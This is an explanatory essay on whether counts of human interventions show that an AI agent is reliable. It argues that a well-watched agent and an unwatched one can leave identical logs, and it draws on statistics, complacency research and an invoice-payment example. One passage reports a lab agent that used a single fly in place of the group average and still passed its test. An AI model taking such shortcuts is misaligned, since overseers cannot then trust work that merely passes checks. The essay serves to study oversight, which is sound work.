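# Telling reliable AI agents from unsupervised ones: what intervention metrics can and cannot show

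## What do intervention metrics count?

An intervention metric measures how often people step in while an automated system is working. Engineers have kept such figures for robots and self-driving cars for years, and companies now keep them for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions, often many in a row, towards a goal. A typical metric is the intervention interval, the time or number of actions between one intervention and the next. An interval can be long because the agent makes few errors or because nobody is checking its work.

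Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The dashboard shows that the agent has run for nine days without a human correction. The agent may pay bills of up to 500 dollars, and a manager has to decide whether to raise the limit to 10,000. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that operators can relax approval requirements once agents demonstrate reliability, and should use performance data to decide when. This gives her some reason to take the nine days seriously, but whether they demonstrate reliability depends on what the dashboard counts and what the people around the agent were doing during that time.

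The overseer is the person responsible for watching the agent's work and stepping in when needed. To review an action or output is to examine it closely enough to be able to recognise an error in it, so glancing at a green tick does not count. An intervention is a person stopping, correcting, refusing or taking over the agent's work. Auto-approve is a setting that lets the agent act without asking a person to approve each action. Suppose the overseer at the invoice company switched it on at the end of the second day because he was tired of clicking.

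Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, defines intervention a little more narrowly, as a temporary action after which the automation resumes. He calls a lasting change to the system a reconfiguration. The manager's decision about the limit would be a reconfiguration. He also calls review a precondition for continuous human control, because people can react only to what they see going wrong.

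### Four events that look alike on a dashboard

A person can be involved in the invoice agent's work in four different ways. The overseer might click "yes" to a payment the agent proposes (an approval), or see the agent writing to the wrong supplier and halt it (an interruption). The agent might pause to ask for information, a choice or permission (an agent-initiated stop), such as when it finds two bank accounts on file for one supplier and asks which to use. An accountant might discover a duplicate payment a week later and reverse it (a correction after delivery).

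A dashboard that counts every human contact will show four events. One that counts only corrections will show two, or one if the accountant works in a different system. Under the definition above, the granted approval is not an intervention, although a refusal would have been. Once the overseer turns on auto-approve, the approvals no longer appear in the log, even though the agent is no more or less reliable than before.

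These positions also differ in what a person can see from them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single action. For example, a plan to pay the outstanding invoices may be fine, but the agent may still use the wrong account number. If the agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person is merely notified and can no longer stop the action.

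Some oversight, such as setting limits in advance, produces no event for an intervention metric to count. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, 30.8% of respondents said they review changes step by step, while 50.5% said they set limits beforehand, for instance through configuration. A well-chosen spending limit may prevent more damage than a month of approvals.

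### From an error to an intervention

Most people who read a long interval as a sign of quality have error-driven interventions in mind. For one of these to occur, the agent first has to make a consequential error, that is, do something that an informed overseer would have wanted to stop or correct. Then someone has to look at that piece of work, recognise the error, and act on it. If any of these steps fails, the log stays empty. (The share of consequential errors that get all the way through is the catch rate.)

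*Designing for Robot Wranglers* (2026) describes two Nao robots, small humanoids, that its first author ran at the front desk of a university building in 2019. A rare software bug would freeze the conversation while the robot kept moving its arms until an attendant reset it. An attendant was usually nearby and reset it quickly. Once, however, the main attendant was in a meeting and no one else was free, and the robot kept moving until its joints overheated. The attendant's absence lengthened the time to the next intervention, so judging the robot by that interval alone would make the worst episode look better than the ones in which it was quickly reset.

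*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who review only an agent's outputs cannot reliably catch its errors, so they need to oversee the work while it is under way. An overseer's experience also affects when they intervene, so the same robot could have a different intervention count under a different person. In the experiments of *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices tended to step in on obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped, whereas experts gave the robot more time and stepped in when they detected inefficiency or failure. One participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself.

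An error can also be noticed, or be evident in the record, without anyone correcting it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31% of the runs, something flagged a deviation but no response removed the faulty state. I would not apply these percentages to human overseers, because the evidence was ignored by agents, an AI model did the annotation, and the sample contains only failures.

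People also intervene when the system has made no error. Herrmann describes a plant operator who rejects an AI system's warning that a pump needs replacing. She has a spare ready and wants to find out whether the prediction is right. Her rejection is an intervention, even though the warning may have been correct.

### Time between interventions and time between failures

Reliability engineers have an older measure, the mean time between failures. *The Applicability of ISO/IEC 25023 Measures to the Integration of Agents* (2021) describes it as the average time between failures in normal operation, and the failure rate as the number of failures per unit of time. Someone has to detect the failures, but the quantity is a property of the machine and its conditions of use. Mean time between interventions counts human acts instead of failures, so it also depends on whoever is watching the machine.

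The arithmetic is simple. The robot company Tommoro Robotics, in *Habilis-β* (2026), divides the length of a run by the number of interventions:

$$\text{MTBI} = \frac{T}{K}$$

where T is the running time and K the number of interventions. In a one-hour logistics test, the company's robot reached 137.4 seconds, which works out at about 26 interventions, against 46.1 seconds, or about 78, for the model it used as a comparison. The company calls this a reliability metric, and in this setting the name is fairly reasonable. An intervention there means either that an operator aborted the run or that the robot failed to finish a task cycle within a time limit. A timer goes off whether or not anyone is paying attention. The invoice agent has no such timer for a payment to the wrong account.

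Another common formula measures how much of the time people are involved. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, give a general intervention rate, which for N runs of T time steps each amounts to

$$\rho_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{I}[m_{i,t}=1]$$

Here m equals 1 at every step with an active intervention, so the result is the average share of steps that involve one. One ten-step takeover and ten one-step takeovers give the same rate, although the mean time between interventions differs tenfold. The formula also counts both stopping and asking for help, so it merges two of the four events above.

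Studies differ widely in what they count as an intervention. Tommoro counts an operator's emergency stop as one. *WildOS* (2026), a study of a robot that searches for objects outdoors, counts the whole run as a failure if the robot is stopped to prevent a collision, and uses "intervention" to mean rescuing a robot that has made no progress for over 60 seconds. *AutoInspect* (2024) reports a mean of 78 hours between interventions for an industrial inspection robot, but excludes 12 of the 25 interventions as minor. If the 78 hours are running time divided by the other 13, counting all 25 would give about 41 hours.

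The AutoInspect deployment should also worry the manager because its interventions came in clusters. Its longest stretch without a serious one was 14 days, more than four times the mean, so a robot that needs serious help about every three days on average can still go two weeks without it. Her own figure is even harder to interpret because her K is zero, which leaves T/K undefined. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) dealt with this by excluding missions without interventions when it analysed the distribution of intervals. That is defensible for a robotics paper, but it doesn't help someone whose entire record is one such mission.

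*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) observes that when someone intervenes, nobody sees how the episode would have ended otherwise. The robot might or might not have hit the shelf. If k of n episodes end badly and m end in an intervention, the share that would have ended badly without help is between k/n and (k+m)/n. With 200 episodes, 4 known bad outcomes and 10 interventions, that share is between 2% and 7%. This calculation assumes that somebody knows how the other 186 episodes ended, and nobody knows that for an unwatched agent.

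### From robots to AI agents

The measure came out of a staffing problem: how many robots can one person supervise? *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) sets out the older vocabulary. Neglect tolerance is the time from an operator's command until the robot's performance drops notably, and interaction effort is the time the operator then spends on it. Together they give the robot's attention demand, the fraction of the operator's time that it takes up:

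$$\text{RAD} = \frac{\text{IE}}{\text{IE}+\text{NT}}$$

A robot that needs one minute of help after every nine minutes alone has an attention demand of 10%, so one person could in principle run ten of them. Researchers call the number of robots one person can run the fan-out.

Neglect tolerance, defined this way, depends on the robot's performance, but it is easier to log what the operator does. *Large-Scale Autonomous Gas Monitoring for Volcanic Environments* (2026), which reports on a legged robot on Mount Etna, uses the same term for the time between operator interventions. The difference mattered little on Etna because operators were following the robot closely, and the researchers could give a cause for each of the four interventions on the first mission, two of which were due to misjudgements of fine ash. With a less attentive operator, the robot's performance could drop long before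 anyone stepped in, and the time between interventions would then overstate its neglect tolerance.

*Workflow Complexity for Collaborative Interactions* (2017) was one of the papers that brought neglect tolerance and fan-out to software agents. It warned that high values are not good in themselves, since doctors, for example, may want a less independent agent. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020) found that intervention counts were widely used as a proxy for the performance of autonomous systems, but said they needed more study before they could become a standard.

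The interval between interventions is good enough for some purposes. A company that wants to know how many people it must employ to answer its agents' questions should count every interruption, because a needless one takes as much staff time as a necessary one. Someone who wants to describe how autonomously a product runs can also report the interval as it is. Robot developers can use the interventions themselves, since a person's takeovers supply corrective training data, as Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*. These uses don't require the interval to measure reliability, but deciding how far to trust an agent with larger payments does.

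### How companies supervised their agents in 2025

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues conducted the most detailed survey of working practice, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Of those responses, 86 concerned systems in production or in a pilot phase. Their best-known result, based on the 60 respondents who answered the question, is that 68% of these deployed agents execute at most ten steps before human intervention, and 47% at most four.

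This finding describes limits that the builders chose, and it doesn't show that most agents go wrong within ten steps. The survey question was how many steps "can execute autonomously until user input is required", and the interviewed teams said that they restrict their agents on purpose. In this section's terms, the survey mostly measured approvals and agent-initiated stops. An agent with a ten-step limit will have short intervals even if it never makes a mistake, so short intervals are no better evidence of unreliability than long ones are of reliability.

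Human checking was common among these teams. Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to validate outputs, and 52% used another AI model as a judge. At one company, the agent only recommends actions, and engineers carry them out. But the question asked which methods give respondents confidence in the quality of their system's output, so the answers don't show how many errors those methods catch. Some teams learn of errors late. One that automates insurance work told the interviewers that it gets feedback only through real consequences, such as financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

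The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Agents have also changed quickly since 2025, so the survey's wording may stay useful longer than its numbers. It offered respondents four roles that a system might require of its user: operator, approver, observer and "optimizer". Only the optimizer's description includes actively stepping in to make corrections. The observer passively checks that the agent is operating as expected. As long as nothing goes wrong, a very careful observer leaves the same intervention log as one who isn't watching.

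## Why can reliable and unwatched agents leave the same record?

A few interventions in a log show only that the overseer caught some errors. They make the log look more trustworthy than an empty one, because someone was evidently watching, but the overseer could have missed anywhere from zero to hundreds of other errors.

How often errors lead to interventions depends on the catch rate, c, and on the error rate, λ, which is the number of consequential errors the agent makes per hour, whether or not anyone notices them. If b is the hourly rate of interventions that have nothing to do with errors, like the plant operator's, the total intervention rate is

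$$r = \lambda c + b$$

The catch rate is review coverage (the share of the agent's work that anyone reviews) multiplied by the chance that the reviewer recognises an error and acts on it. An overseer who reviews one task in twenty and stops four out of five errors in those tasks has a catch rate of 4%. An overseer who reviews every task but recognises almost no errors can have the same catch rate, and both leave the agent practically unwatched.

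### Two agents with 16 interventions each

Leaving b aside for now, we can compare two agents over 1,000 hours. Agent A makes consequential errors about once every 50 hours, and its overseer catches most of them. Agent B makes them once every two and a half hours, and very few are noticed.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per hour | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 4% |
| Expected errors in 1,000 hours | 20 | 400 |
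| Expected interventions | 16 | 16 |
| Mean interval between interventions | 62.5 hours | 62.5 hours |
| Expected missed errors | 4 | 384 |

Both agents have an intervention rate of 0.016 per hour, because 0.02 × 0.80 and 0.40 × 0.04 both equal 0.016. Errors that lead to no intervention accumulate at a rate of λ(1 − c), and Agent B leaves 96 times as many as Agent A. If the two agents paid invoices, a manager comparing their dashboards would have no reason to prefer either.

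Many other agents would produce the same dashboard. One might make 16 errors in 1,000 hours and have all of them caught, while another makes 1,600 and has 1% caught. If each of the 16 interventions corrected a real error, the agent made at least 16 errors, but the count puts no upper limit on how many it made.

### Why a longer record does not help

Under the simplest assumptions, the two logs match in pattern as well as in average. Agent B's log records only a small fraction of its many errors, but it would look no more irregular than a nearly complete log.

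Suppose that errors arrive as a Poisson process, which means that they come at a constant average rate and that the time since the last error has no bearing on when the next will come. Suppose also that the overseer catches each error with the same chance c, independently of the others. In any very short stretch of time dt, the chance of an error is λ dt, and the chance of an error that the overseer catches is λc dt. Earlier events change neither figure. The caught errors therefore form a Poisson process of their own, with rate λc, and the chance that an interval lasts longer than t hours is

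$$P(\text{interval} > t) = e^{-\lambda c t}$$

For both agents, the probability that an interval between interventions lasts longer than t hours is e^(−0.016t), so about 20% of each agent's intervals last longer than 100 hours. The two agents are also equally likely to have two interventions in one afternoon.

The same holds for the number of interventions K in T hours. To get it, add up every possible number of errors n, each weighted by the chance that the overseer catches exactly k of them:

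$$P(K=k)=\sum_{n\ge k} e^{-\lambda T}\frac{(\lambda T)^n}{n!}\binom{n}{k}c^k(1-c)^{n-k}=e^{-\lambda cT}\frac{(\lambda cT)^k}{k!}$$

λ and c appear only as a product on the right-hand side. Any record is therefore equally probable under Agent A and Agent B, and a manager who initially thought the two agents equally likely should still think so after 100,000 hours. By then she would have recorded about 1,600 interventions and would know the product to within about 5%, but she would be no closer to knowing either factor. Statisticians say that such factors are not identifiable from the data.

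Real error rates vary. An agent may have a bad week because the tasks are harder, and the interventions on the AutoInspect robot came in clusters. Keeping each event with a fixed chance is called thinning, and *Branching-stable point processes* (2015) gives the thinning result for both Poisson processes and Cox processes, which are Poisson processes whose rate itself varies at random. *Joseph Mecke's last fragmentary manuscripts* (2017) restates Mecke's theorem that a process in time is a Cox process if and only if, for every catch rate above zero, some pattern of errors would produce it by thinning. A clustered record that fits a Cox process is therefore consistent with any constant catch rate above zero, so the manager still cannot tell from the record alone whether the agent is reliable or unwatched.

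The theorem also implies that a record too regular to be a Cox process rules out some low catch rates. For example, interventions exactly 60 hours apart could not come from an overseer who catches 4% of errors at random. In a real office, though, such regular timing would probably come from a calendar reminder.

### Under-reported diseases and bail decisions

Epidemiologists face the same problem because health services record only some of the cases that occur. Their standard model has the same two steps. Cases arise at rate λ, and each is recorded with probability p. In *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021) point out that, without further assumptions, p = 1 is "always a valid solution". For agents, this means any intervention count is consistent with an overseer who missed nothing.

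Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, studied tuberculosis in Brazil. Notification is mandatory there, but the World Health Organization estimated the detection rate at 91%, 84% and 87% for 2012, 2013 and 2014. In their model, the number of unreported cases has a mean of (1 − p)λ regardless of how many cases were reported. For Agent B, that means roughly 384 missed errors in 1,000 hours, whether its log contains 10 interventions or 22. They also show that the ambiguity doesn't depend on the Poisson assumption, because the reported counts still depend on the product pλ when the true counts follow the negative binomial, a more variable distribution.

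In principle, the manager could separate the error rate from the catch rate by letting the first depend on task difficulty and the second on who is on duty, then fitting both. But this needs a lot of data and some knowledge from outside the log. Brennan and colleagues simulated a simple version with 50 observations, one variable that affected the true rate and another that affected reporting. Even when the second variable had a strong effect, the data could not establish whether it raised or lowered the chance of a report. Stoner and colleagues add that fitting the model cannot by itself show whether a variable affects the error rate or the catch rate. If interventions drop at night, the agent may be getting easier work or the overseer may be asleep, and the model can fit the data under either explanation.

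The timing of caught errors might also help to estimate the catch rate, but this requires knowing how all of an agent's errors are linked over time, which nobody has observed. If errors tend to persist from one day to the next, missing some of them should weaken the correlation between neighbouring days in the record, and one could try to work backwards from the weakened correlation to the catch rate. *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018) shows that this depends on correctly specifying how the hidden process is linked over time.

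A different kind of information does help. Stoner and colleagues supplied an outside estimate of the average reporting rate, and other researchers have used a subset of cases known to be complete. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) used duplicate reports, since the first report of an incident establishes that it exists and later ones show how readily people report it. Ecologists face the same difficulty when they count animals without marking them. In *On the reliability of N-mixture models for count data*, Barker, Schofield and colleagues (2018) advise anyone who needs the true number to collect extra data on the chance of detection. For agents, the nearest equivalents are planted errors, which someone deliberately puts into the work, and random audits, which thoroughly recheck a random sample of the work.

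Machine-learning researchers came to a similar problem through bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases him, so the judge's own decisions determine which outcomes anyone can use to evaluate those decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this example to explain why it is hard to compare a predictive model with human judges. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the observed label as

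$$Y = Z\,Y^*$$

where Y\* is the true label and Z is 1 if the selection process reveals it and 0 otherwise. In an intervention log, Y\* would be 1 for a task with a consequential error, and Z would be 1 if the overseer would catch it. A zero in the log can then mean a good task or an error that nobody caught.

This framing shows that overseers choose what to look at, which the disease models can obscure by using a single reporting probability. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on selected outcomes estimates how often something happens among the cases a human picked, which may differ greatly from how often it happens overall. If the overseer at the invoice company opens only payments that look odd, the error rate among them will probably be higher than among the rest. If he opens short, easy ones because it is late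 on Friday, the rate will probably be lower.

Statistical corrections exist, but they require that the choice of cases depend only on information in the record and that every kind of case have some chance of selection. When the person choosing can see more than the record contains, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* can in general offer only a range of possible values. The second condition is also easy to break. If nobody ever opens a payment below 50 dollars, reweighting the larger payments cannot recover the error rate among the small ones. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as having to evaluate a new decision system with data generated by the one it would replace. The manager has much the same problem, because she wants to decide whether the agent needs less oversight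 using a log that its current oversight produced.

### When nobody has intervened at all

The manager's record contains no interventions, so the mean interval between interventions is undefined. She can still put an upper limit on the error rate if she knows what fraction of errors the overseer catches. Suppose the agent made 3,000 payments in its nine days, each with the same independent chance q of containing a consequential error, and the overseer would catch every error. The chance of seeing no interventions is then (1 − q)^3000. The largest q that leaves at least a 5% chance of this is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

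Under the rule of three, the upper 95% limit on an event's probability is about 3/n after n trials without the event. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. It credits the formula to Hanley and gives it for n above 30. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

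If the overseer would catch only a share c of the errors, what the clean record limits is qc, so the limit on the error rate itself becomes

$$q_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n\,c}$$

With a catch rate of 4%, the limit rises from 0.1% to 2.5%, so the same 3,000 payments without an intervention could include up to 75 errors instead of 3. With a catch rate of 0.1%, the limit reaches 100%, and the record can't rule out any error rate.

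The invoice overseer switched on auto-approve at the end of the second day. Suppose the agent had made 600 payments by then, he would have caught 80% of any errors in them, and nobody looked at the other 2,400. The record is worth about 480 fully checked payments, so the limit on the agent's error rate is 3/480, or roughly 0.6%. Even that limit holds only if the agent was no worse in the last seven days than in the first two.

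Software engineers had the same difficulty when they tested programs on large numbers of cases. Most analyses assumed that testers would see every failure. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight showed in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* (1992) that when testers miss failures, the usual calculation gives too much confidence in the upper limit on a program's failure probability. Testers could still establish very low limits in some cases, but they could not always be as confident in them as they liked without very strong assumptions about how errors are detected.

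A rough calculation shows how such doubt can persist. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody is looking at the payments at all. Suppose also that an agent like hers, if someone were watching properly, would have a 30% chance of completing 3,000 payments without an intervention. If nobody is looking, a clean record is certain. By Bayes's rule, the chance that nobody is looking is now

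$$\frac{0.10 \times 1}{0.10 \times 1 + 0.90 \times 0.30} \approx 0.27$$

The clean record has made her more suspicious of the oversight, and on these assumptions she is right to be.

### What can separate Agent A from Agent B

The two agents leave the same record only if the catch rate stays constant and is the same for every error. Neither condition is realistic, and any violation of either leaves traces in the log.

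Attention may vary by shift. If the day and night shifts are equally long, Agent B's overall catch rate of 4% might be 8% during the day and zero at night, and all of its interventions would then fall in the day. Agent A, with steady errors and steady checking, would have about half of its interventions at night, and the chance that 16 of them would all fall in the day is about 1 in 65,000. The manager could easily tell these two agents apart from the timestamps, but could not tell B from a well-watched agent that makes errors only by day, perhaps because the awkward invoices arrive during office hours. To exclude that possibility, the manager has to know something about the work or the rota that the log doesn't contain.

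She could also assign overseers to hours at random. A large difference between their correction rates would then be unlikely to come from the agent. Suppose one overseer makes 0.016 justified corrections per hour and another makes 0.20. Then the agent makes at least about 0.20 errors per hour, ten times Agent A's rate, and the first overseer has been missing most of them.

An overseer's attention may also depend on how recently the agent visibly failed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect but passed the checks participants could run in two, and visibly failed those checks in two. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they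 resolved 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

If the effect is real, one catch makes the next more likely, and interventions will tend to cluster even when errors do not. But errors can cluster too, so a cluster of interventions in the log has at least two possible explanations. Estimates of the catch rate from such patterns are also fragile. Link, Schofield and colleagues (2018), in *On the robustness of N-mixture models*, found that when ecologists estimate animal populations from repeated counts, small changes in detection that the model leaves out can badly distort the estimate. The usual tests of model fit were unlikely to reveal the problem.

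The kinds of error in the log may be more useful than their timing, because people catch conspicuous errors more readily than quiet ones. Participants in the coding study easily identified the visible failures but resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects, and the share resolved ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. An agent prone to the easier defect could therefore draw about nine times as many interventions as an agent that made the harder one equally often, even if the same people checked both. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a set of user studies of an agent that operates a computer, people who checked a detailed list of the agent's steps also missed small errors with a large impact.

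Suppose half of Agent A's 20 errors are obvious, such as a payment that bounces, and half are subtle, such as a payment that goes through to the wrong account. An overseer who catches 80% of both kinds will log eight of each. Agent B's 16 interventions might all concern bounced payments, while 384 payments to wrong accounts go unnoticed. A manager who reads the descriptions and finds only bounced payments has reason to worry that subtle errors are being missed, but not proof, since some agents may make only obvious errors. A few subtle errors in the log are more reassuring, because they show that someone was looking closely enough to catch them at least some of the time.

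### Falling rates and frequent interventions

Managers often watch the trend rather than the level, and hope to see interventions become rarer as the agent improves. The trend is a product as well. If the intervention rate falls by 80%, the error rate may have fallen by 80%, or the catch rate may have, or the two may have moved in opposite directions. Suppose an agent starts with 80 interventions per 1,000 hours and a few months later has 16. At least three histories fit:

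| | Errors per hour | Catch rate | Interventions per 1,000 hours | Missed errors per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Later, if the agent improved | 0.02 | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| Later, if checking slackened | 0.10 | 16% | 16 | 84 |
| Later, if the agent got worse and checking collapsed | 0.40 | 4% | 16 | 384 |

The last history is plausible because it requires only that the company give the agent harder work while its overseer loses interest, and people tend to check less when a system seems to be working well. Real improvement can also lower the catch rate. Developers can fix only the errors they hear about, which are mostly the ones that overseers catch. For example, an agent might make 20 conspicuous errors a month, all caught, and 20 subtle ones, all missed. If its developers fix every conspicuous error, interventions drop from 20 to zero, but errors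 drop only by half, and the overseer catches none of those that remain.

Frequent interventions are no easier to interpret, because b can be large. If Agent A has a nervous overseer who also steps in needlessly once every five hours, its intervention rate rises from 0.016 to 0.216 per hour, and its mean time between interventions falls from 62.5 hours to less than five. It then looks more than 13 times worse than Agent B on the dashboard. A built-in ten-step limit has the same effect. Systems of similar accuracy can also need very different amounts of human checking. Wang and colleagues cite an evaluation called READY in which two systems differed by 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone, but needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of their work to reach the same reliability target.

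Recording a reason for each intervention would help to separate b from the rest, but the person who stepped in may not know whether it was necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a software monitor in a self-driving car that can either allow a planned manoeuvre or step in. They note that a safe outcome after braking does not necessarily show that braking was necessary. In their invented log of six decisions, the monitor steps in three times, which is as often as it should have, but one of those interventions was needless and it allowed one manoeuvre that it should have stopped. To identify the needless interventions, an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without them from data logged beforehand, and Salako and Muhammad warn that the answer depends on the model used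 to do this.

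## Why do people check less when a system works well?

The catch rate tends to fall along with the error rate, because someone who keeps checking and finding nothing has less reason to check. Suppose an agent improves from 0.10 consequential errors per hour to 0.02, and its overseer starts checking less, so that his catch rate drops from 80% to 20%. Interventions per 1,000 hours fall from 80 to 4, which makes the agent look twenty times better, but it makes only five times fewer errors, and the number of missed errors falls only from 20 to 16.

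Psychologists call this slackening automation complacency, and they were measuring it decades before anyone had an AI agent to supervise.

### Watching a machine that never changes

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people run a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The participants did the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For the others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

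After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the changing one. Steadiness, which operators of agents hope for, seems to have mattered as well as quality, because the constant condition included a routine that was constantly poor. The usual summary, that people stop watching a machine that works well, mentions only quality. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people seemed to catch more silent defects just after a visible failure, which also suggests that occasional visible failures keep people checking.

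The effect disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only task, and they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Parasuraman and Manzey, who reviewed the later research in 2010, likewise concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found that experts are also prone to it and that simple practice does not cure it. People who oversee agents usually have other tasks, since companies buy agents largely to free people for other work.

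### Missing what rarely appears

People also miss rare things when they look at every item. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, similar to X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. They also decided much faster that a picture had no tool when tools were rare. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

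Having fewer errors still helps, even though people miss a larger share of them. At the higher rate, 1,000 pictures contain 500 tools, and people would miss about 35, compared with three of the ten tools at the lower rate. But the number of catches falls from 465 to 7, a 66-fold drop, although the tools became only 50 times rarer. Anyone judging by the catches would therefore overstate the improvement by about a third.

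The distortion is worse for the rarest items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A log of their catches would understate the frequency of the rarest items, relative to the common ones, by a factor of more than three. If the invoice agent makes an error very rarely, such as paying a fraudster, its overseer is most likely to miss it.

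*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and airport security officers. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses came from answering too fast, and that people could fix their mistakes if they were allowed to change their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of trials and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. A chance to change the last answer would do little for an overseer whose attention had drifted.

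*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies for missing rare targets that Wolfe and other researchers tried, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was giving people occasional bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on their answers, and it also made them raise more false alarms. Searching a picture takes seconds, and someone reading through a change to a program may behave differently, but it would be surprising if rarity made no difference there.

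### Trusting the plan and the tests

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Most of them rarely watched an agent while it worked. They reviewed the results afterwards, often by checking something quicker to read than the code. Some read the plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes.

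Developers tended to trust the agent when they were working on things they didn't know well. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and reported that the code "looked legit". Review coverage was 100%, but it is hard to say how likely the developer was to recognise an error.

The developers took shortcuts for practical reasons. Someone else's code takes longer to read, and each fix an agent makes may change something elsewhere, so the reviewer has to start again. They also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of serious software because colleagues would base decisions on it, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

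Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most of the 17 gave their agents small tasks. The interviews also covered only one point in time, so they can't show that anyone checked less as the agents got better. They do show what people rely on instead when full review takes too much effort.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, gives an example of how much work checking can take. Five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. Few people would read all of that to check the names of two cities.

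Passi and Singh also did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where they saw an agent pass a test with a flawed method. The laboratory's team had asked the agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance. The team found the substitution only when it examined how the agent had reached its answer, which the lead researcher called "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same shortcut could give a wrong answer with another batch of flies.

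The same researcher described an error that is even harder to notice. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one. If an agent passes data between them without adjusting for the difference, every label can shift by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment in the fly's walk.

Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent and the agent's failures are harder to notice. The fly examples support the second reason but provide little evidence about complacency, because the team's job was to test agents and its members checked the agents' work with unusual care.

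### Tired overseers and lost skills

Catch rates can also fall because overseers lose skill, not just because they become complacent. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies her idea to AI agents. The more an automated system does, the more its operator's skills and grasp of the situation fade, so the operator is least prepared when he has to step in. An overseer who has not matched an invoice to a bank account by hand for a year may look straight at a wrong account number and see nothing odd. Telling him to concentrate won't help, because he has lost the skill to recognize the error.

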